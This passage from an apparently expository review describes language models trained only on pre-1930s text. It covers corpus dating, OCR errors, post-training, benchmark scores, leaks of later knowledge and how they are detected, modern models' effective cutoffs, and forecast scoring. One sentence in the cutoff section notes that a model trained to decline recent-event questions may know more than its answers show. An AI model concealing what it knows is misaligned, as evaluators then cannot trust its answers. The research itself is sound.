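Harvard's dates come from its library catalogue. Cargnelutti and colleagues ignored dates with missing digits, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the 1800s. They also ignored the dates of periodicals, because the catalogue usually gives the years the whole series ran, not the year of each volume. Luo and colleagues relied on the first date in each record. They later found that this had let in volumes published long after 1913 from long-running serials, one of the leaks examined in the next section.

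Web text can also be misdated, but with the opposite effect. Both DatedGPT and PIT-4B use FineWeb, a filtered collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, or its educational subset. *DatedGPT* explains that FineWeb's dates record when a program copied each page, so a page dated 2015 may be from the 1990s. Kelly and colleagues instead describe them as publication dates.

Dating a text by when it was copied is mostly harmless for a knowledge cutoff. The text can't be newer than the copy, so a filter using the copying date excludes some permissible text but admits nothing written after the cutoff. Dating a serial by when it started is a bigger problem, because the filter then admits every issue of a serial that began before the cutoff, including issues published after the cutoff.

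### Transcription

Nothing was published digitally in 1930, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to convert an image of every page in a vintage corpus into text. Older OCR programs do badly on faded print and complicated layouts. In one transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, "Emerald City" becomes "Emerald Cit4" and whole lines turn into punctuation.

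Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription quality by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on conventional OCR reached 30 per cent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 evaluations. Simple automatic cleaning, with fixed rules that find and repair typical errors, raised this to about 70 per cent. Levine and colleagues call the measure "learning efficiency" but do not give a formula for it, so the order of the three transcriptions is more informative than the exact percentages. Even so, the result suggests that transcription errors cause some of the apparent gaps in a vintage model's knowledge.

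Newer OCR systems built on modern language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. These systems fill in illegible words using patterns learned from training data that includes modern text. The group is therefore developing its own "vintage" OCR system and plans to retranscribe Talkie's entire corpus.

Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books with an OCR quality score above 92 and British Library pages with a score above 80. They also rejoined words that the OCR software had split and dropped fragments that were mostly capitals or symbols. This filtering probably removes more cheap, badly printed books than expensive ones, which would narrow the range of authors a little further.

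Lowry-Duda and colleagues deleted less in their cleaned edition of the Harvard books, which has 217 billion tokens. They removed only page numbers, running headers and pages scanned twice, and labelled other material so that developers can choose what to leave out. The labels mark the language of each paragraph, passages that recur elsewhere in the collection, and the parts of a book around the main text, such as forewords and indexes. Each paragraph also has a score in bits per byte, which helps developers find garbled text.

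### A period token list and repeated passes

Before training, the developer needs a list of tokens. Luo and colleagues made theirs from their own corpus, although borrowing one built from modern text would have been easier. They used a standard method, byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the list is full. A list built this way from pre-1913 text can't include a token for "website", as one built from web text might. This probably protects only slightly against leakage, because the model learns almost nothing from a token that never appears during training. A practical advantage of a period list is that it splits common period words into fewer pieces.

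Old text is so scarce that developers may have to train a model on it more than once. TypewriterLM was trained on its 54 billion tokens 2.59 times, for a total of about 140 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter. Talkie's 260 billion tokens come to 20 per parameter. PIT-4B, which could use text from the web, was trained on 250 per parameter. Repeated passes help, but eventually a model learns less from repeated text than it would from new text. A developer with a fixed stock of old text therefore can't get a much better model just by adding parameters and computation.

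### Post-training without modern answers

Post-training needs example answers, and most of these are modern. GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. Kelly and colleagues also used modern examples but removed those that referred to events after the cutoff. The remaining examples still carry the style and assumptions of the 2020s.

Levine and colleagues started from old reference books, whose regular structure makes them easy to turn into requests and responses. An encyclopedia entry, for instance, can answer a question about its subject. The team used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and collections of fables, and fine-tuned Talkie on the resulting pairs. Breen thinks these books helped give the conversational version the manner of a late Victorian parlour, although the base model has learned a lot about the 1920s.

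The developers used modern models for the rest of the fine-tuning. Talkie answered artificial prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Direct preference optimization then made the answers that the judge preferred more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the developers generated conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6 and fine-tuned Talkie on the better ones.

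Talkie did not learn from existing chat transcripts, but a modern model took part in the conversations that finished its training. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this feedback, a smaller, earlier version answered in numbered lists like those in a modern web article. Levine and colleagues hope that vintage models will eventually be good enough to act as the judges.

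For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues wanted a rule that a program could enforce. An answer is allowed only if every word *w* in it satisfies

*w* ∈ V(*p*) ∪ A,

where V(*p*) is the set of words in a source passage *p* from before the cutoff, and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program makes allowances for word endings and OCR errors, and discards every answer that still breaks the rule.

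The questions do not have to follow that rule. Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned TypewriterLM to write a question for any given answer, and ended up with 287,860 usable pairs. They also made a few longer dialogues, some with replies copied word for word from Hansard debates.

*DatedGPT* applies nearly the same rule to web pages, with about 60,000 pairs for each year, and concludes that the pairs contain no information from outside the source document. That conclusion is too strong, because the rule restricts only the words, so a pair can still assert something its source does not. For example, a medical article of 1910 might discuss both a fungus and diet as possible causes of beri-beri. A modern model could write "diet is the cause of beri-beri" using only words from the article, and the program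 would accept it. The rule still makes such leaks rarer and keeps out modern vocabulary, which free-form answers can include.

It does not seem to reduce quality much. On 376 prompts suitable for a historical model, a judge preferred the TypewriterLM version tuned on the small set to GPT-1900 nearly half the time (46.5 per cent), though TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters. *DatedGPT* offers a better comparison because it changes only the examples. It tuned Kelly and colleagues' base model on its own restricted pairs instead of the original filtered ones, and the model's average score on general tests rose from 40.3 to 44.0 per cent.

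### How capable the models are

Levine and colleagues tested how training on old text affects performance by training a modern twin of Talkie on FineWeb with the same amount of computation. Talkie does about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions are about things nobody knew in 1930. When the researchers removed these questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

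They suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining difference. The comparison can't confirm this, because the twins differ in date, transcription quality and subject. A third model, trained on recent printed books run through the same OCR software, would help to separate the effect of date from the effects of the other two.

Luo and colleagues compared several vintage models on two standard tests, ARC and HellaSwag. ARC has multiple-choice questions on school science, divided into an easy set and a challenging set. In HellaSwag, the model reads a short description of an everyday scene and chooses the most plausible of four endings. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

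| Base model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in period prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 | not tested |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 | not tested |
| GPT-1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Talkie-1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, 2019) | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern, 2025) | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

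Scores are percentages. The smallest vintage models do little better than guessing on the harder questions. Talkie is the best vintage model, but on the ordinary version of HellaSwag it only matches GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about an eighth as many parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small model for 2025, scores far higher than both.

The last column comes from an experiment on wording. Luo and colleagues first removed the HellaSwag questions that required knowledge from after 1800, which hardly changed any model's score. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM each gained about four points, while GPT-2 XL lost seven and Qwen3-4B lost twelve. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant, but its gap with Qwen3-4B shrank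 from 16 points on the original test to less than two.

The vintage models did better on the rewritten questions, while the modern models did worse. Rewriting may have made some questions easier or harder, and Claude only imitated old prose, but neither problem explains this difference. A vintage model that fails a test written in modern English may therefore have had trouble with the English. The comparison with Talkie's twin suggests that the subject of the questions also matters a great deal in tests of knowledge.

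Vintage models also fail to recall many events from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked each model to explain them and give the year. The conversational version of Talkie did both correctly for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff, compared with 6.2 per cent for the best version of TypewriterLM, 5.6 per cent for GPT-1900 and 0 per cent for TimeCapsuleLLM. The test included only events that a modern Gemini model could also explain and date, so it favours events that people remember today over those that seemed important at the time. Still, a model that cannot recall most major events before its cutoff is poorly equipped to reason about later ones.

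Models with recent cutoffs do better for their size, probably because their developers have more text and cleaner text. Kelly and colleagues say that eliminating lookahead bias requires giving up "very little" performance. That is fair on HellaSwag, where PIT-4B, the largest point-in-time model, scores 72.2 per cent and Google's Gemma 3 4B, a model of the same size not built to avoid lookahead bias, scores 76.0. The gap is much larger on ARC-Easy, where they score 54.4 and 81.8. Averaged over seven tests of common sense and comprehension, PIT-4B scores 58.1 per cent and Gemma 3 4B 69.2. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 averages 58.5, so PIT-4B performs about as well on this measure as an ordinary model a quarter of its size.

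## How later knowledge leaks in and how leaks are detected

Talkie's training text should have ended with 1930. When Levine and colleagues asked the model who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. It got two of the dates wrong, but all three correspond to real laws of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. Someone in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but nobody could have guessed the names of his laws.

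An early 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie clearly had information about Roosevelt's presidency, and the released 13-billion-parameter model also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute these leaks to imperfect filtering. "Contamination-free by construction" therefore describes the developers' aim, and anyone who tests such a model has to check how much later information it contains.

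### Wrong dates

The simplest leak is a recent document with an old date. Luo and colleagues asked an early version of TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is 1913, about the Civil Rights Act. Their question mentioned that the Act abolished segregation but did not include the year, which the model correctly gave as 1964. They traced the answer to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue dates this serial by its first year, 1789, so a much later volume passed the date filter. The passage they found also mentions fair housing legislation, which Congress passed in 1968, so the volume dates from at least 55 years after the cutoff.

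The same fault let in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882, and with it information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. A third leak appeared in the model's answer to a question about the International Labour Organization, which included the detail that a conference in Washington had established it in 1919. Luo and colleagues have not yet found the source of this leak.

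Some collections have no publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* is a classical Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840. Its developer at first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The corpus contained very little from after 1644 apart from scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. When a model trained on it was given the names of the emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it correctly began the name of the next.

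Even an accurate date can let in later text if it belongs to the original work and the corpus contains a later translation. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a Polish corpus for the years 1800 to 1918 and three small models trained on it. One of the corpus's two sources is a library of literary works, which Kocur filtered by the literary period the library assigns to each work, regardless of when it was translated. Kocur later found 90 documents that were certainly too recent, including 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. These documents make up 0.04 per cent of the corpus. Counting every work from this library whose author or translator lived past 1918 gives an upper limit of 0.38 per cent.

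### Later additions to old books

An old book may contain newer text, because publishers add forewords and scholars add notes, often in a style close to the original. The cleaned *Lüshi-1840* corpus still includes a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and two other books with afterwords from 1914 and 1921. A smaller Chinese model was meant to be trained only on text up to 1424, but its developer found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 per cent of the training documents. Such notes are a particular problem for rediscovery tests, because editors often write them to explain what later scholars found.

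Libraries and scanning companies add text too. Luo and colleagues had to remove ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", donors' names, web addresses and fragments of HTML. They note that TimeCapsuleLLM, which has a cutoff of 1875, still sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". A stamp like this gives a model almost no information about later events, so it hardly matters for a test of forecasting, but it shows that the developer's cleaning missed some of the added text.

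Transcription software can also insert modern facts into a page that had none. Levine and colleagues report this about newer systems but do not give an example or say how often it happens. This may be the hardest of these leaks to find, because the book is old and its date is correct. Someone would have to compare the text with the image of the page to confirm it.

### Modern models in post-training

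Later knowledge can also enter through the modern examples used in post-training. For PIT-4B, Kelly and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to discard examples that were not "timeless". They prompted it to check for facts that could become outdated, not for facts that nobody knew at the cutoff. One sample text labelled timeless in the prompt is about React 18, a tool for building websites, introducing a feature called concurrent rendering. That will always be true, but React 18 came out in 2022, so a model with a 2013 cutoff should not learn it. Most of the post-training examples concern formatting, mathematics and programming, which limits the harm.

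A modern judge can also change a model's style and assumptions without adding any facts. *Chronologic*, by Underwood and colleagues, provides a partial check because it tested Talkie before and after post-training. Talkie ranked a real period answer highest on 39.5 per cent of gap-filling questions before post-training and 37.4 per cent after. On longer passages, the share fell from 24.9 to 23.8 per cent. Claude's judging therefore seems to have done little to make Talkie prefer modern wording when comparing sentences written by others. Talkie's score on questions of knowledge and inference fell much further, from 44.0 to 25.1 per cent, but a drop in accuracy is not in itself evidence of a leak.

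### What survives

Evans pointed out that later interests affect which texts archives keep, even if every word in those texts is old. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, the doctoral students Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) note that much of the past was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed. Five months before Talkie's release, Farr met two of its developers and asked what they would include and how they would acknowledge the gaps, but she found them only vaguely interested.

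Their complaint is mainly about whose writing is missing, and much of that bias already existed in 1930. Such bias becomes a leak when someone's later knowledge influences which texts are selected. Suppose a library threw out most of its minor physics journals in 1960 but kept the ones that had published early work on quantum theory. That work would appear more often in a model's training data than in what people read at the time, and the model might give it more weight than they did.

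Nobody has measured the size of this effect in a vintage model, and doing so would be difficult because the discarded journals are no longer available for comparison. A developer can at least record where the text came from. Kocur reports that 78.6 per cent of the Polish corpus came from one digital library in Kraków, so the corpus reflects what that library chose to acquire and scan. The Polish National Library has a better newspaper collection, but Kocur could not access its server when collecting the text.

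### Filters and what they cost

A date filter is the first defence, and the cases above show how it fails. The next is usually a list of words that should not occur before the cutoff. Such a list is hard to make because words that seem too modern can appear in old text. Kocur found that "Stalin" was already a surname in the Polish press in 1914, and that the Polish words for tank, airport and aeroplane were all in use by 1918. The phrase "Polish people's republic" appeared in political writing of 1905 to 1907, about four decades before that state existed. Four-digit years also caused false alarms. An encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the transcription software had misread 1289, and a report from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan would run until then.

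Kocur therefore gave some signs of modern text more weight than others. Any document containing "Hitler", "Gestapo" or a modern copyright notice was removed. Weaker signs, such as "internet" or a date after 1918, counted only if the document also used enough modern spelling. Together with a check for duplicates and some smaller checks, these rules removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47 per cent of the text. The number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

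That zero only confirms that the program did what Kocur told it to do. A modern book that avoids modern words and dates will pass. When Kocur read some of the borderline documents, one was a pamphlet about negotiations in 1920. *Lüshi-1840* reports a better audit, which searches the cleaned corpus for signs of later text that the filter did not use. It found 14 dates between 1841 and 1850, which the filter missed because its list of emperors started one reign too late. It also found at least four whole books that appear to be from after the cutoff.

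Levine and colleagues used an n-gram classifier for Talkie, which scores a text by how many of its n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) are typical of later writing. It can pick up combinations of ordinary words that no keyword list would include. But it judges whole documents, so a two-page modern foreword may barely change the score of a 400-page book. Filtering paragraph by paragraph avoids this problem. The *Lüshi-1840* filter deleted suspicious paragraphs from 797 books and lost only 0.16 per cent of the text.

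A stricter filter also removes more genuine text. The word "telefon", which may look modern, appears in 72,719 of the 298,102 documents that Kocur collected, so banning it would have removed almost a quarter of them. Excluding all serials would have kept the Civil Rights Act out of TypewriterLM, but in the Polish corpus the same rule would remove most of the scanned text, because periodicals provide 81 per cent of it. The *Lüshi-1840* developer left out 825 books that could not be dated, which biases the corpus against genres with poor records.

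Over-filtering could especially harm a forecasting test, because a filter that deletes every mention of a future year also deletes much of what people at the time wrote about the future. Besides the loan, Kocur's false alarms included a comic story from 1905 set in 1953 and cost estimates for a canal. A separate cleaning step, which removed lines with too few alphabetic words, deleted 52 per cent of all the digits in the corpus, many of them in tables and price lists that a forecaster would want.

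The strictest defence in post-training is Luo and colleagues' rule that an answer may use only words from an old source passage. The rule limits what the examples can add, but has no effect on later knowledge the base model already learned. The International Labour Organization leak came from a version of TypewriterLM trained under this rule.

### Surprise before and after the cutoff

Since no filter catches everything, developers also test the finished model. For this, Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT, a benchmark of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines.

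One test measures surprise in bits per byte. The model receives the opening "What do you think about the following event:", followed by a description of the event and its year. Only the description and year count towards the score. If the cutoff worked, later events should be harder to predict. For Talkie's base model, average surprise rose from 1.138 bits per byte before the cutoff to 1.605 after it. For TypewriterLM's base model, it rose from 1.235 to 1.604. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model included as a control, showed no such rise for events in the early twentieth century.

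This is good evidence that the models were not trained on most later writing. It can't rule out leaks, because it is an average over about a thousand events. Suppose Talkie had learned of 2 per cent of the later events and predicted them as well as earlier ones. Its average would fall by 0.02 × (1.605 − 1.138), or less than 0.01 bits per byte, which is too little to notice on a graph.

The rise is also gradual. In Luo and colleagues' results, surprise begins to increase shortly before the cutoff. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that Talkie's surprise increased most for the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off. Wording explains some of this. Kocur's largest model needed 8.17 bits per byte for "NKWD", the Polish name of Stalin's secret police, but only 0.73 for the Polish phrase meaning "Second World War", because each of its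 words was common in 1900.

*Lüshi-1840* tested what the surprise measure can detect by training two small models on the same text, except that one also received court records and other books from after 1840. These additions made up only 2.7 per cent of its training text. For the model without the additions, accounts of events after 1840 were 33 per cent harder to predict than accounts of earlier events, relative to a modern model. For the model with them, the later events were only 16 per cent harder. The two models' results began to diverge for events of the 1820s, where the added records start. The measure therefore responds when a model has been trained on a systematic record of a period, but it did not reveal the scattered notes and forewords that the developer already knew were in the corpus.

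### Recall

The other test is the recall test from the previous section, in which a model has to explain an event and give its year. Luo and colleagues left out events whose description contained a year and events that the Gemini model could not recall, which left 1,744. Gemini also graded the answers. The strict criterion requires the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, and the relaxed criterion drops the requirement for the year.

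| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the large set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the small set | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
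| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The figures are percentages of events recalled. For Talkie, 719 of the events fall before the cutoff and 1,025 after it. For TypewriterLM, 576 fall before the cutoff and 1,168 after it.

The last column doesn't reliably rank the models by leakage, because the scores also depend on how well each model recalls what it has read. TimeCapsuleLLM appears cleanest and Talkie most contaminated, but TimeCapsuleLLM answered only 0.5 per cent of the questions about events within its own period. Even if a tenth of the 1,350 later events had leaked into its training text, it would probably have recalled at most one of them. Post-training can also affect recall. Tuning tripled Talkie's score on later events, from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent, but raised its score on earlier events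 sixfold, so it may simply have made Talkie better at answering questions about things it had already read.

### Estimating how much has leaked

One way to allow for a model's general weakness is to divide the two recall rates:

share of later events that leaked ≈ recall after the cutoff ÷ recall before the cutoff

For the tuned version of Talkie on the relaxed criterion, this gives 0.9 ÷ 53.3, or about 1.7 per cent. For the version of TypewriterLM tuned on the large set, it gives 0.6 ÷ 20.3, or about 3 per cent. By this estimate TypewriterLM has the larger leak, although it recalled fewer later events.

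These percentages come from few events, about nine for Talkie's 0.9 per cent and about seven for TypewriterLM's 0.6 per cent. Given chance variation, the leak could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3 per cent for Talkie and from 1 to 6 per cent for TypewriterLM, so the results do not establish which model has the smaller leak.

The estimate also assumes that a model recalls a leaked event as easily as an ordinary one, which is unlikely. TypewriterLM's training data may include thousands of books that discuss the Battle of Waterloo, but only a few misdated volumes that discuss the Civil Rights Act. If Talkie recalls leaked events a quarter as often as earlier ones, the true share is nearly 7 per cent.

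An average over all the years up to 2025 can also hide a leak concentrated in a few of them. Most of what Talkie is known to have learned from after its cutoff concerns the 1930s and 1940s, the years on which a researcher would most want to test a model from 1930. If, for example, 200 of the 1,025 later events fell in those two decades and all nine leaks were among them, the leak rate for that period would be about 8 per cent.

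But some of the nine may not be leaks. Haile Selassie became emperor of Ethiopia in November 1930, when Mussolini had ruled Italy for eight years and Italy already had colonies on Ethiopia's borders. If a question described Italy's 1935 invasion of Ethiopia, Talkie could name both leaders without having been trained on any text from after 1930. It would still get a point under the relaxed criterion, because naming a participant counts as new information.

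The strict scores suggest that something like this did happen. If 1.7 per cent of later events had leaked, and Talkie answered questions about them as accurately as it does for earlier ones, it should have given about six fully correct answers with the right year, but it gave none. Either some of the nine were good inferences or Talkie learned too little about the leaked events to date them. The count also varies between runs. In an earlier run, Talkie gave the right year for the New Deal.

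To tell a leak from an inference, a researcher can look for details that nobody could have worked out, such as the title of a law, and search the training text for a source. Luo and colleagues could do this for TypewriterLM because they had the corpus. The most convincing check would be to remove the suspect volumes, retrain the model and see whether the answer disappears, but this is practical only for a small model.

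If a model's answer replaces a later event with the closest equivalent from the model's own period, its training data probably did not describe that event. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, Kocur's largest model gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and described the union as a dynastic one.

### Stated and effective cutoffs in modern models

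Modern models don't have clean cutoffs either. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose text each model predicted best. For models trained on the Pile, a collection with three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, that month was March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted Wikipedia text from mid-2019.

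Cheng and colleagues found the reason by searching the training data. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and the software meant to remove duplicates misses copies that differ slightly. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles came in from other sites. This mostly makes a modern model's effective cutoff earlier, whereas leaks make a vintage model's later, so the date attached to a collection is a poor guide to its contents.

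The version of a document that a model knows best can be older than the latest information it has learned. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied Cheng's method to more models, and across 13 base models it gave a date that was on average 2.71 years before the end of the training data. Their own method, based on verb tense, came much closer to the end date.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 to find where a model's knowledge ends. Some models had more than one cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate for events after February 2023 and then almost stopped answering correctly after December 2024, close to the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic reports. Asking a model for its cutoff was unreliable. When asked, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, but its accuracy dropped in September 2023, and OpenAI's stated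 date was July 2024. A model trained to decline questions about recent events may also know more than its answers show.

Newer models show similar discrepancies. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, gave models multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days. Anthropic lists May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but it seemed to have no more knowledge than models with a January 2026 cutoff. Accuracy also declined gradually, which Shankar attributes partly to thin coverage of the most recent months and partly to models guessing events in the near future. As with Talkie and Ethiopia, it is hard to tell knowledge from a good guess about events just after the cutoff.

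With a modern open-weight model, a tester can avoid leakage by asking only about events after the developer released the weights. Pęzik and colleagues note that the release date is a hard limit on what such a model can know, whatever its stated cutoff. Talkie was released in April 2026, so its release date cannot rule out leakage on a question about 1936.

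## Predicting events after the cutoff

Even if a vintage model had no leaks, a tester would have to decide what counts as a prediction. The model may give a high probability to a sentence that describes a later event. It may give a probability for a question with a deadline, such as whether two named states will be at war by the end of 1940. Or it may turn the day's news into numbers that help a trader choose shares. Researchers have tested models with old cutoffs on sentences about later events and on choosing shares. They do not seem to have scored one yet on questions with deadlines, which are what most people mean by forecasting.

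### Surprise at later events

The closest thing to a forecasting test of Talkie is the experiment that measured its surprise at events from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature. Levine and colleagues present it as an early attempt to understand how a vintage model anticipates the future. Surprise rose most for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. If the curve measured foresight, it would mean that Talkie anticipated the 1930s fairly well and the 1960s badly, and that after some point an extra decade made events no harder to anticipate.

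The experiment was inspired by work on TLM-1, a model that Duderstadt and Helm (2026) describe in *A Model of the Language Process*. Unlike a vintage model, TLM-1 started as a recent model, which Duderstadt and Helm trained further on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019, with a year label in front of every text. During training they hid the label 90 per cent of the time, along with some of the words, so the model learned to guess both the year from the words and the words from the year. By the end it guessed the right year 70 per cent of the time.

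The labels alone did not keep the years apart. When Duderstadt and Helm gave TLM-1 the sentence "President [blank] made a speech today", its likeliest name was Obama whatever the year. They corrected this with Bayes' rule:

P(name | sentence, year) = P(name | sentence) × P(year | name, sentence) ÷ P(year | sentence)

The first factor on the right is how likely the name is when the year is ignored, and it was the source of the preference for Obama. They replaced it with equal weights for the four most likely names. The other factors then put each president in the right years.

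Duderstadt and Helm found that TLM-1's internal representations of the 30 years lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order. They conjecture that one could extend the curve past 2019 to forecast how likely a piece of future language is, but they did not test TLM-1 on anything after 2019, or on descriptions of events. Even if the method works, it would forecast what people will write, which is related to what will happen but not the same.

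### Why the curve is not a measure of foresight

The cost of a description in bits has, roughly, two parts:

bits = −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(wording | event)

Only the first part depends on foresight. Suppose a 1930 model gave some later event a probability of 1 in 100, which is a surprise of 6.6 bits. Perfect foresight would have removed all 6.6 bits, or 0.066 bits per byte in a description 100 bytes long. On HISTORY-EVENT, the set of Wikipedia events that Luo and colleagues built, Talkie's average surprise was 0.467 bits per byte higher after the cutoff than before it, an increase seven times as large. Many events were much less likely than 1 in 100, particularly once the description includes names and places, but a single unfamiliar surname can add more bits than the difference between a good forecaster and a poor one.

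Luo and colleagues count the year itself in the score, which also adds to the surprise. Writers before 1913 had few reasons to mention 1987, so its digits are harder to predict, whatever happened that year.

The results for Llama 3.1, the modern control, also make the curve hard to read as a measure of foresight. The set contains 38 events from after Llama's 2023 cutoff, and Llama's surprise was 42 per cent higher for these than for earlier events. For Talkie the increase was 41 per cent. Llama's later events came about two years after its cutoff and Talkie's up to 95 years after, so a measure of foresight should have differed clearly between them. Thirty-eight events is a small sample, and Llama may have memorised some descriptions of the earlier events word for word, since they come from Wikipedia. Still, the similar increases suggest that much of the rise comes from the loss of memorised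 facts and phrases at the cutoff.

A test with single words has the same weakness. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) checked their yearly series of models for leaks by having each model fill gaps in sentences about presidents and major events. One sentence described a pandemic that hurt the world economy in 2020 but left out the name of the disease. Every version of ChronoBERT with a cutoff from 1999 to 2019 answered "influenza" or "Ebola". Influenza was a sensible guess in any of those years, but it counts as wrong because the right answer was a word that hardly anyone outside virology was using.

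The same test produced a few false successes. In 156 attempts at naming a president who took office after the cutoff, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT were right five times, each time about Donald Trump's return in 2025. Four of those answers came from ChronoGPT, which had received a list of earlier presidents that already included Trump. According to He and colleagues, the correct answers came from repetition and a preference for recent or famous presidents. No model named a first-term president in advance, and none correctly filled any of the 152 gaps about later events. These results are good evidence against leakage, but they don't show much about what the models could have foreseen.

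A better experiment would compare each real event with a matched event that did not happen. The two descriptions should have the same length, style and date, and preferably the same words. "Germany invades Poland in 1939" and "Poland invades Germany in 1939" contain exactly the same words, so new vocabulary can't explain a preference for one of them. The useful number is the difference:

D = bits for the false description − bits for the true one

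If D is positive for clearly more than half of the pairs, the model has some information about which events happened. This pair would be a poor choice for Talkie, because some details of the Second World War leaked into its training text. The false events also need to have seemed plausible to people at the time, or the model could pass just by rejecting implausible ones. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report such a comparison.

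### Scoring a probability

Users can also ask Talkie about the future directly. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, when someone asked whether a second world war was coming, its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". But the answer also referred to "smouldering animosities" and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as places where fighting might start. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. The answer gives no probability or date, so there is no way to settle whether it was a bad miss or an impressive forecast.

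A question that can be scored needs a deadline, a rule for deciding the outcome, and a number. A base model does not have to state the number in words. The tester can end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

*p* = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

The result can change with the phrasing, so it is safer to average over several versions of the question, including some where the answer "No" means war.

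The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which Li and colleagues used for the Metaculus questions: the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the questions, with lower scores better. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that the score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what it really believes. This is easy to check. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

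*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the one before it is smallest when *p* = *q*, so both exaggerating and hedging make the expected score worse.

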